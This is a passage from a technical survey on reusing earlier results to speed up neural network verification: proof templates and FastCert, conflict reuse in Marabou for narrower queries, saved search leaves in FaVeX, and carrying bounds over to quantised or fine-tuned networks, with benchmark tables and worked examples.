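At layer 1, a template that matched every query would save almost three quarters of the time, but the real template matched too few to save much. At layers 3 and 4, the measured speedup is already close to the best possible, so better templates there could add little. The largest gain would come from templates that match more queries in the first two layers.

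Storing one template at layer 2 and another at layer 3 worked slightly better than using either layer alone. It took 1.09 seconds per image, a speedup of 1.93. Adding templates at the same layers was not worth the extra time. Using four templates for the quarters of the image instead of one for the whole image raised the match rate by less than one percentage point, but increased the time per image from 1.11 to 3.49 seconds. This configuration had the most matches but was much slower than the ordinary verifier, which took 2.14 seconds without templates.

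On the CIFAR-10 photographs, where only about a third of the queries matched, the best speedup was 1.41×, with a template at layer 3. With a template at layer 1, verification took 9% less time than without one, although only 0.1% of the queries matched. Skipping the rest of the network for one query in a thousand can't save that much time, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. Small savings on the photographs may therefore not come from templates.

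### Patches and rotations

In their main experiments, Fischer and colleagues used the first 100 test images of each collection and averaged three runs on a desktop processor. The verifier used zonotopes, with one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3. For 2×2 patches on digits, the speedup was 1.9× on a network with seven layers of 200 neurons and 2.0× on one with nine layers of 500. On photographs, it was 1.3× and 1.2× for networks of the same sizes. For 3×3 patches, it was about 1.6× on digits and 1.3× on photographs.

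Geometric changes gave larger savings. Each digit could rotate by up to 2 degrees in either direction while its contrast changed by up to 10% and its brightness by up to 1%. The verifier split these ranges into smaller parts, which produced 64, 216, 512 or 1,000 queries per image, according to Das and colleagues, who later reused the setup.

| Queries per image | Images proved robust | Queries matched | Time without templates | Time with one template | Speedup |
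|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 73% | 73.1% | 3.06 s | 1.87 s | 1.6 |
| 216 | 91% | 91.0% | 9.29 s | 3.81 s | 2.4 |
| 512 | 93% | 94.2% | 20.64 s | 7.48 s | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 94.9% | 38.50 s | 13.38 s | 2.9 |

Dividing the input region more finely helps because smaller regions produce smaller abstract states, which are more likely to fit inside the template, and because the time spent building the template is spread over more queries. An engineer could use the time saved to prove more instead of finishing sooner. With a template, the verifier ran 216 queries in 3.81 seconds and proved 91% of the images robust, compared with 64 queries in 3.06 seconds and 73% without one.

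Wide rotations were less favourable. When a digit could turn by up to 40 degrees either way, the verifier divided the range into 200 parts and took 11.79 seconds without templates. A single template matched 38.0% of the parts and cut the time to 9.15 seconds. Three templates, each built around a different angle, matched 58.5% and cut it to 8.34 seconds, a speedup of 1.4. The additional templates were worth their overhead because one template could not cover images turned through such different angles. The verifier proved 82.1% of the individual parts but the whole range for only 15% of the images, because a single unproved part leaves the image unproved.

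### Why templates for unseen images save so little

Templates built in advance from training images matched fairly often but saved much less time. Fischer and colleagues tested them on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. They stored up to 25 templates per digit at each of layers 3 and 4, then verified regions around all the MNIST test images. With pixel changes of up to 0.05, the ordinary verifier took 292 seconds for the whole set.

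| Templates | Regions matched | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 292 s |
| Boxes, one per digit and layer | 20.7% | 275 s |
| Boxes, up to 25 per digit and layer | 59.2% | 243 s |
| Boxes, up to 25, enlarged further where provable | 60.6% | 241 s |
| Boxes with half-space cuts, up to 25, enlarged further | 65.2% | 247 s |

The best configuration saved 17% of the time. The saving is limited mainly because the templates sit late in the network. A match at layer 3 skips two of the five layers, and a match at layer 4 skips one. Of the 60.6% of regions that matched the enlarged boxes, about half matched at layer 3 and the rest at layer 4. If all layers take equally long, these matches can save at most 0.3 · 2/5 + 0.3 · 1/5, or 18% of the work, so the measured saving is near the limit.

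The half-space cuts, which trim unsafe corners off a box, raise that limit to about 21%. But a template can have 30 cuts, and checking them took more time than the additional matches saved. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, the best match rate fell to 54.5% and the largest saving was 12%.

These times leave out the work of building the templates, which takes hours according to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen. The best configuration saved 51 seconds over 10,000 queries, or about 5 milliseconds per query. At that rate, recovering each hour spent building templates would take roughly 700,000 later queries on the same network. A team that retrains its network every month might never run that many on one version.

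### How to measure whether queries have enough in common

The 2022 experiments covered only a few networks, most of them trained to be easy to verify. In 2026, Das and colleagues investigated how well templates work on a wider range of networks and why the match rate varies so much.

They attribute this to unstable neurons. Any neuron that is unstable in a query is also unstable in a template that covers that query, and too many unstable neurons make the template impossible to prove.

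Joint stability measures how far the queries agree on which neurons are stable. It is the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a fraction p of the queries. For example, in a layer of five neurons with four queries, neurons A and B might be stable in all four queries, C unstable only in query 1, D unstable only in query 2, and E unstable in all four. Joint stability is then 40% at p = 1, because only A and B are stable in every query, and 80% at p = 0.75, because C and D also count. A template for all four queries has at least three unstable neurons (C, D and E), although no single query has more than two. A template that leaves out query 1 can have as few as two.

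If joint stability falls steeply as p rises, different queries have different unstable neurons. A neuron could also be always active in one query and always inactive in another, which would make it stable in each query but unstable in any template that contained both. Das and colleagues looked for such neurons and found none.

### Effects of training method, layer and dataset

The study compared six training methods on both digits and photographs, with 100 images per network:

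- Standard training only tries to classify the training images correctly.
- PGD training (projected gradient descent) searches for a damaging change to each training image and teaches the network to resist it.
- SABR computes provable bounds on small, carefully chosen parts of the region around each image.
- TAPS combines provable bounds with a search for damaging changes.
- CURE trains for several kinds of input change at once.
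- CPD (certified patch defence) trains with provable bounds for patches placed anywhere in the image.

The last four are forms of certified training, which generally gave higher match rates, probably because it favours features that survive changes to the input. Of the two certified networks that differed so much at layer 2 on digits, the TAPS network had the higher match rate and the CPD network the lower. Das and colleagues found similar patterns for patches and geometric changes.

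With standard and PGD training, match rates were low mainly in the early layers for digits but throughout the network for photographs. Networks trained with SABR and TAPS had some matches at layer 1 on digits but none there on photographs. One possible reason is that digits are simple enough for a network to reduce them to general features within a layer or two, while photographs require more layers.

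Joint stability usually rose and fell with the match rate, but there were exceptions. In the early layers of the standard and PGD networks for photographs, for example, many neurons were jointly stable but almost no queries matched. Joint stability does not measure where a neuron's interval lies or how wide it is.

The relevant measure is joint stability at a p near the match rate one hopes to achieve, because a template can be useful without covering every query. Few neurons may be stable in 99% of the queries even when most are stable in 70%. On the CURE network for digits, 60% to 80% of the queries matched from layer 2 onwards, although the drop in joint stability at p close to 1 suggested poor prospects for a template.

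### How FastCert decides whether to use templates

Joint stability helps to explain a match rate, but a verifier can estimate the rate itself from a small sample. FastCert, the tool that Das and colleagues built, does this for each image before the main run:

1. At each candidate layer, it builds sets of one, two and four templates.
2. It draws 200 of the queries it will have to settle, propagates them to the layer and counts how many match each set.
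3. It uses the cost formula to calculate the break-even match rate for that layer and number of templates, and discards any set that falls short.
4. It keeps the remaining set with the highest match rate. If no set remains, the layer gets no templates.

If no layer passes, the verifier runs as it would without templates. FastCert skips a layer from the start only if its break-even rate exceeds 100% for every number of templates. With the overhead estimated above, it would still try layer 6 of a seven-layer network, because a single template there needs a match rate of only 35% to break even. It would always discard the set of four templates, which would need a match rate of 140%.

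Das and colleagues chose 200 queries after trying samples of between 10 and 600, ten times each. The estimates varied a lot up to about 150 queries and settled at about 200. This fits sampling theory, which gives a standard error of 7 percentage points with 50 queries and 3.5 with 200 if the true match rate is 50%. In almost all cases, the match rate was far enough from the break-even rate that such errors would not change the decision. One exception was a patch-trained digit network with two templates at layer 1, where the two rates were nearly equal and even 600 queries were not enough to decide.

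The selection rule picks the set of templates that matches the most queries, even if a smaller set that matches slightly fewer would save more time overall. It also assesses each layer as if no other layer had templates. When templates at layer 2 have matched most of the queries, fewer are left for layer 3 to match, but each one that remains must still be compared with the layer 3 templates. On one digit, FastCert used two templates at each of layers 2 and 3 and one at each of layers 4 and 5.

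### Results on 48 configurations

To test FastCert, Das and colleagues used queries from Calzone and CoVerD, the tools that prove robustness to a few changed pixels by checking larger sets of pixels. The attacker could change three pixels, but a single query could let 100 or more vary. They used 750,000 queries per network, 75,000 for each of ten images.

Das and colleagues compared FastCert with the ordinary verifier and with the fixed policy from 2022, which always stores one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3. They tested 48 configurations, covering every combination of six networks, two image collections, two sources of queries and two shapes for the abstract states (boxes and zonotopes). The table gives the speedups over the ordinary verifier for Calzone's queries with zonotopes. A value below 1 means templates slowed verification.

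| Network | Digits, fixed policy | Digits, FastCert | Photographs, fixed policy | Photographs, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD, large | 1.91 | 2.10 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CPD, medium | 1.28 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| CPD, convolutional | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| CURE | 1.12 | 1.24 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| PGD | 0.91 | 1.17 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| Standard | 1.21 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The fixed policy was slower than the ordinary verifier in 19 of the 48 configurations. Its speed ranged from 14% slower to 1.91 times as fast. With 75,000 queries per image, building the templates takes hardly any of the time, so nearly all of the slowdown comes from comparing queries with templates that don't match.

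FastCert ranged from 4% slower than the ordinary verifier to 2.10 times as fast. It was faster than the fixed policy in 46 of 48 configurations, tied in one and slightly slower in one, and on average it was 1.13 times as fast. A separate abstract by Das and colleagues gives 1.3, but the timings in the paper support 1.13. Where templates didn't help, the average slowdown was 1.6% for FastCert and 10.1% for the fixed policy.

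FastCert's 48 speedups over using no templates were also modest, averaging 1.24, with 25 of them below 1.10. The ordinary verifier took about 70 hours in total for all the configurations, and FastCert finished 7 hours sooner than the fixed policy. Much of FastCert's value comes from avoiding losing time on networks where templates should not be used.

On the PGD network for digits, only 0.5% of Calzone's queries matched the fixed templates at layers 2 and 3, so the fixed policy lost time. FastCert chose layers where 88.7% matched and got a speedup of 1.17. That speedup is small for such a high match rate, which suggests that most of the matches came late in the network.

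FastCert's published match rate on the CURE network for digits is 85.3%, but the verifier could prove only 44.5% of the queries. Since a matched query counts as proved, the rate is apparently a share of the proved queries only. That would mean about 38% of all queries matched, which fits the speedup of 1.24 much better.

### Networks where templates help most

Certified training usually raises the match rate but doesn't guarantee a useful one. Using zonotopes, FastCert matched 90.2% of the proved queries for the standard digit network, which had no certified training. It matched only 31.5% for the CURE photograph network, despite that network's certified training. A team can't tell from the training method alone whether templates are worthwhile, which is a good reason to sample.

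Templates depend on successful proofs, and the way a network is trained can also reduce how many the verifier finds. Das and colleagues left the SABR and TAPS networks out of the speed test because the verifier could prove far fewer of Calzone's and CoVerD's queries on them. These networks had some of the best match rates in the earlier study, where queries changed at most 30 pixels. A network can therefore suit templates for small changes but be of little use for testing them on large ones.

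On convolutional networks, high match rates brought almost no speedup. For photographs with zonotopes, FastCert matched 84.5% of the proved queries on the convolutional network but achieved a speedup of only 1.08. It could use templates only in the fully connected layers near the end, after the verifier had already done the slow convolutional work. If comparisons took no time, these figures would mean a match skipped only about a tenth of the work. The simple formula, which assumes that all layers take equally long, would greatly overestimate the speedup here.

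A template match can skip more work in a larger network. A match at layer 2 saves seven ninths of the work in a nine-layer network and five sevenths in a seven-layer one. The large CPD network gained more than the medium one in every comparison, but its match rates were also higher. In the patch experiments by Fischer and colleagues, the larger network for photographs matched slightly more queries than the smaller one but had a smaller speedup, 1.2 against 1.3. Nobody has yet tested templates on networks close in size to the largest in the yearly verification competition. The largest network in the FastCert test had 8,448 neurons.

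The shape of the abstract states can matter as much as the network. On the standard network for digits, templates matched nine tenths of the proved queries when the states were zonotopes and none when they were boxes. Changing the shape can also save time without any reuse. On the medium CPD network for digits, Das and colleagues ran Calzone's queries in 5,293 seconds with zonotopes and 4,310 with boxes, and proved slightly more of them with boxes. Das and colleagues left DeepPoly out of the comparison because it was about eight times as slow as zonotopes on that network with CoVerD's queries.

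### Limits of the evidence

All the speed tests of FastCert use queries about a single image. Das and colleagues suggest sharing templates between images, or using them for global properties, as future work. The tests therefore don't cover properties like those of ACAS Xu, which constrain a network over a whole operating region. They also don't cover verifiers that run many queries at once on a graphics processor, where matched queries may leave gaps in the batch that the cost formula ignores.

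FastCert uses the formula to calculate the break-even rates, so the assumption of equal time per layer also affects its decisions. The measured speedups include the actual time for every layer, but FastCert may still choose poorly on a network whose layers take very different amounts of time. Das and colleagues expect a model with a separate time for each layer to improve the tool's choices.

The tests also cover only the incomplete verifier. When this verifier can't prove a query that can't be broken down any further, Calzone and CoVerD normally pass the query to an exact solver. Das and colleagues switched this step off to isolate the effect of templates. In a full run, the exact solver can take a large part of the time, and templates don't speed it up. If it took half the time, doubling the speed of the incomplete verifier would make the whole run only 1.33 times as fast.

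## Keeping what a complete verifier has learned for narrower queries

Templates speed up incomplete verifiers, but a complete verifier spends most of its time splitting hard queries into cases. While doing so, it proves that many combinations of neuron phases contain no violation, and it normally discards these results when the query ends. Elsaleh and colleagues keep them for later queries on the same network. The results remain valid when the later query is narrower, as is often the case when a larger procedure, such as a search for the largest safe radius, calls the verifier repeatedly.

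### What a conflict is and when it stays valid

A conflict is a combination of neuron phases, such as "neuron 12 active and neuron 40 inactive", that the verifier has shown to contain no violation. It belongs to the query for which the verifier proved it. A second query refines the first if it meets three conditions:

- It concerns the same network.
- Its set of allowed inputs is the same or smaller.
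- Its set of forbidden outputs is the same or smaller.

A conflict always remains valid under refinement. Both queries concern the same network, and the first allows every input that the second allows and forbids every output that the second forbids, so any violation of the second query is also a violation of the first. No violation of the first query has the phases named in the conflict, so no violation of the second does either.

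The small network from the first section, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 − h2 + 0.5, shows why a conflict can be reused for a narrower query but may fail on a wider one. The specification requires y ≥ 0. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the output is 2·x2 + 0.5, which is never negative. "Second neuron active" is therefore a conflict on the whole square and on every part of it. If x2 may go down to −0.5, this is no longer true, because the point x1 = 1, x2 = −0.5 makes the second neuron active and gives y = 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip this case and could report a false proof.

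The same applies to the outputs. Relaxing the requirement to y ≥ −0.2 forbids fewer outputs, so the conflict still holds. Tightening it to y ≥ 0.6 forbids more, and the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0 becomes a violation because y = 0.5 there.

Refinement guarantees that a conflict remains valid, but some conflicts remain valid without it. When the second neuron is inactive, y = h1 + 0.5, which is at least 0.5 for any input. This conflict would remain valid however much the region was widened, but the verifier would have to do a new calculation to confirm this.

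### Why a finished proof leaves nothing to inherit

If the verifier proved the first query, every refinement of it also holds and needs no further verification. Conflicts from the first query are useful only if that query timed out or ended with a violation that lies outside the new query.

Suppose an engineer first allows x1 from 0 to 1 and x2 from −0.5 to 1. The verifier splits on the second neuron, finds no violation in the inactive case and records "second neuron inactive" as a conflict. In the active case it finds the violation at (1, −0.5) and stops. The engineer then raises the lower limit of x2 to −0.2, which excludes that point.

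The conflict still holds, so the verifier can treat the second neuron as active from the start. Because h1 is never less than x1 + x2, the output is at least (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 2·x2 + 0.5, which is never below 0.1. This proves the property without a split, whereas a fresh run would have examined both cases.

### How the verifier uses stored conflicts

A real search can produce hundreds of conflicts, and several may have to be combined to rule out a case. Elsaleh and colleagues leave this to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. Each neuron's phase is one true-or-false variable, and each conflict becomes the condition that at least one of its phases must be different. The procedure has four steps:

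1. Before a query starts, the calling program names the earlier queries that it refines. The verifier loads their conflicts into a new SAT solver.
2. The verifier computes bounds for each case as usual. If they rule out a violation, it records the splits that led to the case as a new conflict, unless the query has already recorded a conflict that covers it.
3. If the bounds don't settle the case, the verifier passes the SAT solver every phase fixed so far, including those that the bounds have fixed.
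4. If the conflicts rule out every way of completing these phases, the verifier discards the case. Otherwise it adopts any phases that the conflicts force and chooses the next neuron to split.

For example, take three neurons A, B and C, and three conflicts: "A active, B inactive", "B active, C active" and "B active, C inactive". Once the verifier fixes A as active, the first conflict forces B to be active. The second then forces C to be inactive, which the third rules out. The SAT solver has shown that no violation has A active, so the verifier can discard half of its search tree without computing another bound.

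In the first step, the procedure relies on the calling program to list only queries that the new query refines. Otherwise, the verifier may load false conflicts and miss a violation.

### Finding the largest safe radius

In the first experiment, the program searched for the largest ε at which an image keeps its class when every pixel changes by at most ε. It narrowed an interval containing this ε by trying one radius after another. A proof raised the lower end of the interval, and a counterexample lowered the upper end to that counterexample's distance from the image. After a timeout, the program left both ends unchanged and tried another radius.

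A query with a smaller radius refines one with a larger radius, but the search moves in both directions. Suppose the verifier finds a violation at a radius of 0.05, proves the property at 0.02 and then tries 0.03. The query at 0.03 can inherit conflicts from the one at 0.05 but not from the one at 0.02. Conflicts from a successful proof never help later queries, because every radius tried afterwards is larger.

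Elsaleh and colleagues built their method into Marabou, a complete verifier that several of the Reluplex researchers helped develop. They ran it on 1,000 digit images and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, aiming to find each radius to within 0.001. Reuse cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speedup. It also raised the number of images finished within the time limit from 160 to 185, but more than 800 remained unfinished.

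### Splitting the inputs of a docking certificate

The largest speedup came on queries about docking one spacecraft with another. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) train one network to steer the spacecraft and a second to act as a certificate. Each state consists of the spacecraft's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the certificate assigns it a number. That number must start below a threshold, fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the spacecraft docks, and be above the threshold in every unsafe state. If a verifier proves these conditions, the spacecraft will eventually dock without entering an unsafe state on the way.

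Both networks are small, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons in the controller and two of 30 in the certificate. Training alternates with verification. When the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, the program adds similar states to the training data and retrains both networks. Retraining changes the weights, so conflicts from one round cannot be reused in the next.

Within a round, however, the verifier may have to divide a hard query. Elsaleh and colleagues gave each query 5 seconds. If it timed out, they halved its widest input range and gave each half 7.5 seconds. Quarters got 11.25 seconds, and so on. Each half refines the query it came from, so it inherits all the conflicts found in the unfinished attempt.

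A full training run produced 680 queries. The verifier settled 189 of them within 5 seconds, and Elsaleh and colleagues left these out because they offered no chance for reuse. On the other 491, reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92. The verifier settled all 491 with reuse, but two reached the 1,200-second limit without it.

Excluding the easy queries hardly affects this result. The 491 hard queries took about 11.5 hours in total without reuse and 6 hours with it, while the 189 easy ones took at most 16 minutes. Including the easy queries would lower the speedup to about 1.88.

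### Explaining a classification

The third task was to find which parts of an image determine its class. The program looks for a set of pixels such that, if their values are fixed, the network gives the same class whatever values the other pixels take. The set should be minimal, meaning that no pixel in it could be dropped. The program ranks the pixels by importance, lets a group of them vary and uses the verifier to check whether the class could change. If the verifier proves that it can't, those pixels stay free to vary. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the program tries a smaller group.

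The verifier can reuse conflicts from a failed attempt when it tries the smaller groups, because these free fewer pixels. After a successful attempt, the next query frees more pixels in addition to those already freed, so its region is larger and the verifier can't reuse that attempt's conflicts.

The test used a convolutional network for traffic signs. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could inherit, and Elsaleh and colleagues restricted the comparison to these. Reuse reduced the average size of the final explanation from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, or about 0.5%. For about the first 20 seconds, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead, since recording conflicts takes time. After that, the version with reuse tended to shrink the explanation faster, which may help someone who stops the program early.

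### How so few deductions could save so much time

Elsaleh and colleagues also counted how often the inherited conflicts ruled out a case or forced a phase. The table lists these events as deductions.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded | Deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe radius | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Docking certificate | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
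| Minimal explanation | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

All the figures are averages. The verifier recorded about 13 conflicts for every deduction on the radius task. Each deduction would have had to save about 10 seconds on that task, and about 24 seconds on the docking task, to account for the whole gain, assuming the counts cover a whole task and not a single attempt at verification.

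Savings of this size are possible because one deduction can combine many conflicts and remove a large part of the search tree, as in the example with three neurons. Time limits can multiply the effect on the docking queries. If a half narrowly misses its limit of 7.5 seconds, the verifier has to run two quarters, which can take another 22.5 seconds, so saving one second can avoid all of that extra time if it lets the half finish.

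Some of the speedup may come from another change Elsaleh and colleagues made to Marabou, which keeps the encoded network in memory between queries and replaces only the input and output constraints. They don't say whether the version without reuse had this change. If it didn't, part of the speedup comes from avoiding repeated setup, which would matter most for the docking queries because each one can involve many short attempts. A run with this change but no inherited conflicts would show how much of the speedup comes from each.

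### Longer conflicts apply less often

The number of deductions is also low because the stored conflicts are longer than necessary. The verifier records every split on the way to a case, including splits irrelevant to the result. In the small network with x2 allowed down to −0.5, a verifier that split on the first neuron and then on the second might record "first neuron active, second neuron inactive". Recording "second neuron inactive" would be enough, because h1 can't be negative. This shorter conflict would also rule out the case where both neurons are inactive.

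*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find the shorter version. Its verifier, also based on Marabou, proves that a case contains no violation by adding up multiples of the network's equations until they contradict the bounds on the variables. It then traces the bounds used in the contradiction back to the splits they came from and leaves out all the other splits. Each conflict has its own proof, which an independent program can check. *PICID* uses these conflicts only within a single query, but the rule about refinement would apply to them too.

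On the ACAS Xu properties that every tool in the comparison could prove, PICID took 226 seconds on average and the proof-producing version of Marabou took 366. Shorter conflicts may not explain the whole difference, because PICID also uses a modern SAT solver to direct the search.

These checkable proofs are more valuable when a verifier reuses conflicts in later queries, because rounding errors can produce a false conflict, which would affect every query that inherits it. If the verifier discards its results after each query, a numerical error affects only that query. On a benchmark of 20 queries about control networks, an independent checker rejected two of PICID's proofs. In another case, PICID reported a property as proved although Marabou had found a violation. That proof had marked gaps at the steps PICID could not justify.

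### A slow baseline

In the comparison by Isac and colleagues, NeuralSAT proved the same ACAS Xu properties in 49 seconds on average. It ran without a graphics processor and was 7.5 times as fast as the proof-producing version of Marabou. NeuralSAT came second among the seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in the 2025 competition, which did not include Marabou.

A speedup of 1.35 or 1.92 times over Marabou therefore doesn't show that conflict reuse would beat a leading tool that starts from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues say the method should work with any branch-and-bound verifier, but they tested it only in Marabou. Faster verifiers settle more queries with their first bounds, which leaves fewer conflicts to reuse. They also compute bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor, so a separate call to a SAT solver for each case could take a larger share of the running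 time.

### Reusing the splits when the region grows

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) provides evidence from a faster verifier, which uses the same kind of bounds as α,β-CROWN and handles up to 2,000 cases at once on a graphics processor. The paper's program, FaVeX, also computes explanations but lets each free pixel change only by a limited amount. It often frees one pixel at a time, so each region contains the previous one, and conflicts learned on the smaller region can't be reused on the larger one.

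FaVeX instead saves the cases at the leaves of the search tree and starts the next query from them. Each case is only a list of neuron phases, and together the cases cover every possible combination, whatever the input region. The verifier computes a new bound for each one and splits it further if necessary. Unlike a conflict, a saved case makes no claim about violations, so it can safely pass to a wider region. (A similar method can restart the search after the network's weights change.)

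This safety limits the speedup. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 cases above them, so starting from the leaves avoids slightly less than half of the bound computations if the tree stays the same. Counting bounds alone, the speedup can't exceed a factor of 2. Reusing conflicts isn't subject to this limit, because the verifier can skip leaves too.

On a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, De Palma and colleagues measured speedups not far below that limit. Reusing saved leaves cut the average time to explain a traffic sign from 477 to 275 seconds, and a CIFAR-10 photograph from 198 to 111 seconds. On two convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 neurons, reusing leaves changed the time by less than 2% in either direction. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons, which makes a split that helped with one query unlikely to help with the next. If they are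 right, conflicts would probably rarely apply in such networks either, though nobody has measured this.

Storing too many leaves can slow the verifier down. On the smaller convolutional network, explaining a digit with the complete version of FaVeX took 613 seconds when the program discarded any list of more than 25 leaves, and 786 seconds when it kept every list.

A saved list must include every case, or the next search will miss part of the region. When a search runs out of time, the published pseudocode saves the cases still waiting but leaves out the one the verifier was working on. The implementation that De Palma and colleagues describe avoids this problem because it doesn't start from the leaves of a search that timed out.

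FaVeX gained more from reusing its search for counterexamples. It saves the point that came closest to changing the predicted class and starts the next search there, varying only the newly freed pixels. Adding this to the saved leaves cut the time for a traffic sign from 275 to 55 seconds.

### Which sequences of queries qualify

Whether conflicts can pass from one query to the next depends on how the two specifications are related.

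| Earlier query | Later query | Can the later query inherit conflicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of 0.05 around an image | Radius of 0.03 around the same image | Yes |
| Radius of 0.02 around an image | Radius of 0.03 around the same image | No, the region grows |
| A whole input region | One half of it | Yes |
| Explanation with 100 pixels free | The same with 50 of those pixels free | Yes |
| Explanation with 50 pixels free | The same with one more pixel free | No, the region grows |
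| No other class may win | The digit 3 may not win | Yes, fewer outputs are forbidden |
| The digit 3 may not win | The digit 8 may not win | No, different outputs are forbidden |
| Patch in one position | Patch in another position | No, neither region contains the other |
| Any query | The same query on a retrained network | No, the weights differ |

Many of the large sets of queries from earlier sections therefore don't qualify as they stand. None of the 729 positions of a 2×2 patch is a narrower version of another, and the same is true of the 304,000 boxes of the ACAS Xu table. Calzone's queries do form chains, since it replaces a failed block of pixels with smaller blocks inside it. But the fast verifier it uses for them doesn't split on neurons, so a failed block produces no conflicts to reuse.

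An engineer could create a chain by running a wider query first. For example, a 3×3 patch contains four positions of a 2×2 patch, so the verifier could reuse conflicts from an unfinished search on the larger patch in all four smaller queries. This would save time overall only if the wider query took less time than it saved on the four smaller ones. Elsaleh and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

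It would probably work less well for the ACAS Xu table, where the permitted advisories differ from box to box. A query covering several boxes would have to forbid every output that is forbidden in any of them. Some of those outputs are correct in neighbouring boxes, so the verifier would soon find a "violation" and stop before it recorded many conflicts.

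## Carrying stored bounds over to a compressed or fine-tuned network

Quantising, pruning or fine-tuning a network changes its weights, so none of the templates and conflicts described so far can be kept as they are. The old proof may still help, either because it held with enough margin to cover the changes or because a verifier can quickly re-prove the relevant part. How well this works depends mainly on how much the weights changed and in which layers.

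### How much change a margin can absorb

The small network from the first section computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 − h2 + 0.5. For inputs between 0 and 1, splitting on the second neuron proved that y ≥ 0.5, while the specification required only y ≥ 0. This leaves a margin of 0.5, so an update that never lowers y by more than 0.5 can't break the property, and there is no need to rerun the verifier.

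If an update changes only the last layer, its effect is easy to bound. Adding e1 to the weight on h1 and e2 to the weight on h2 changes the output by e1·h1 + e2·h2. The size of this change is at most the length of (e1, e2) times the length of (h1, h2), where the length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.

In their 2023 paper, Ugare and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about search trees. Suppose that the tree from the old run gave a lower bound LB on the output quantity. The same tree still decides the property after an update to the last layer's weights if the size of the update is at most

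|LB| / (‖C‖ · η)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- The size of the update is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the last layer's weights (the Frobenius norm). The biases must stay the same.
- C lists the coefficients of the output condition, which has the form C·Y ≥ 0 for outputs Y, and ‖C‖ is its length. If one score must exceed another, C contains a 1 and a −1, and its length is √2.
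- LB is the lowest value of C·Y that the verifier's bounds allow in any leaf of the tree.
- η is the greatest length that those bounds allow for the list of values entering the last layer.

In the small network, LB is 0.5 and ‖C‖ is 1 because there is only one output. The hidden values are largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, so η is 2 if the bounds are exact. The theorem then covers any update of size up to 0.5 / (1 · 2) = 0.25. Changing the weight on h2 from −1 to −1.2, as in the second section, is an update of size 0.2, so the property still holds. Changing it to −1.6 is an update of size 0.6, which the theorem doesn't cover, and it breaks the property.

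A change to −1.4 also exceeds the limit, although the lowest output would still be 0.1. The theorem is conservative because it combines the largest hidden values with the lowest output, which occur at different inputs. The hidden values are largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where y is 2.5.

The theorem also applies to failed proof attempts. If the old tree produced a negative bound, too low to prove the property, the same tree will also fail after any update within the limit, and the verifier will have to split further.

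Suppose that the last layer has 50 inputs, five outputs and weights between −1 and 1, and is quantised to 8-bit integers. Rounding moves each weight by about 0.0023 (root mean square), so the update to all 250 weights has a size of about 0.036. If η is 20 and the condition compares two scores, the old proof needs a margin of about 0.036 · 20 · √2 ≈ 1. With 16-bit integers, a margin of 0.004 would be enough.

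### Why changes in earlier layers are harder to bound

Real quantisation rounds the weights in every layer, and later layers can amplify a difference that starts in the first. If each of five later layers can triple the length of a difference, an initial difference of 0.01 could grow to 0.01 · 3⁵ = 2.43 at the output. The actual growth is usually much smaller, because few inputs produce the worst case in every layer, but a proof has to allow for that case.

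A change in an early layer also alters the cases in the old search tree and the bounds on the ReLUs. Ugare and colleagues limit their theorem to changes in the last layer and leave a general version to future work. Their experiments change all the layers, but with a method that computes new bounds for every case.

### Following the difference layer by layer

Differential verification calculates how far the outputs of the old and new networks can differ on the same input. It uses information about the particular update that multiplying worst cases together ignores. If the old proof has a margin of 0.5 and the outputs never differ by more than 0.1, the new network still meets the specification with a margin of at least 0.4.

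Subtracting separate output ranges for the two networks would give a bound too loose to be useful. Suppose an update changes the small network's second neuron to h2 = ReLU(1.1·x1 − x2). Interval arithmetic puts the old output in [−0.5, 2.5] and the new one in [−0.6, 2.5]. Subtracting these ranges implies that the outputs could differ by up to 3.1, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that both networks receive the same input.

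*ReluDiff* (2020) avoids this by pairing each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and bounding the difference between them. In the example, the input to the second neuron rises by 0.1·x1, which is between 0 and 0.1. Applying ReLU to two numbers never moves them further apart, so h2 also rises by at most 0.1. The output can therefore fall by at most 0.1, which proves y ≥ 0.4 for the updated network. The bound is exact because y = 0.4 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

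In a deeper network, the difference at each neuron comes from both the previous layer's difference times the new weights and the change in weights times the old neuron values. The calculation therefore needs the ordinary bounds as well as the differences, but the differences remain small if the two networks are similar. If the networks are identical, every difference is zero, whereas subtracting separately computed intervals would still give a wide range.

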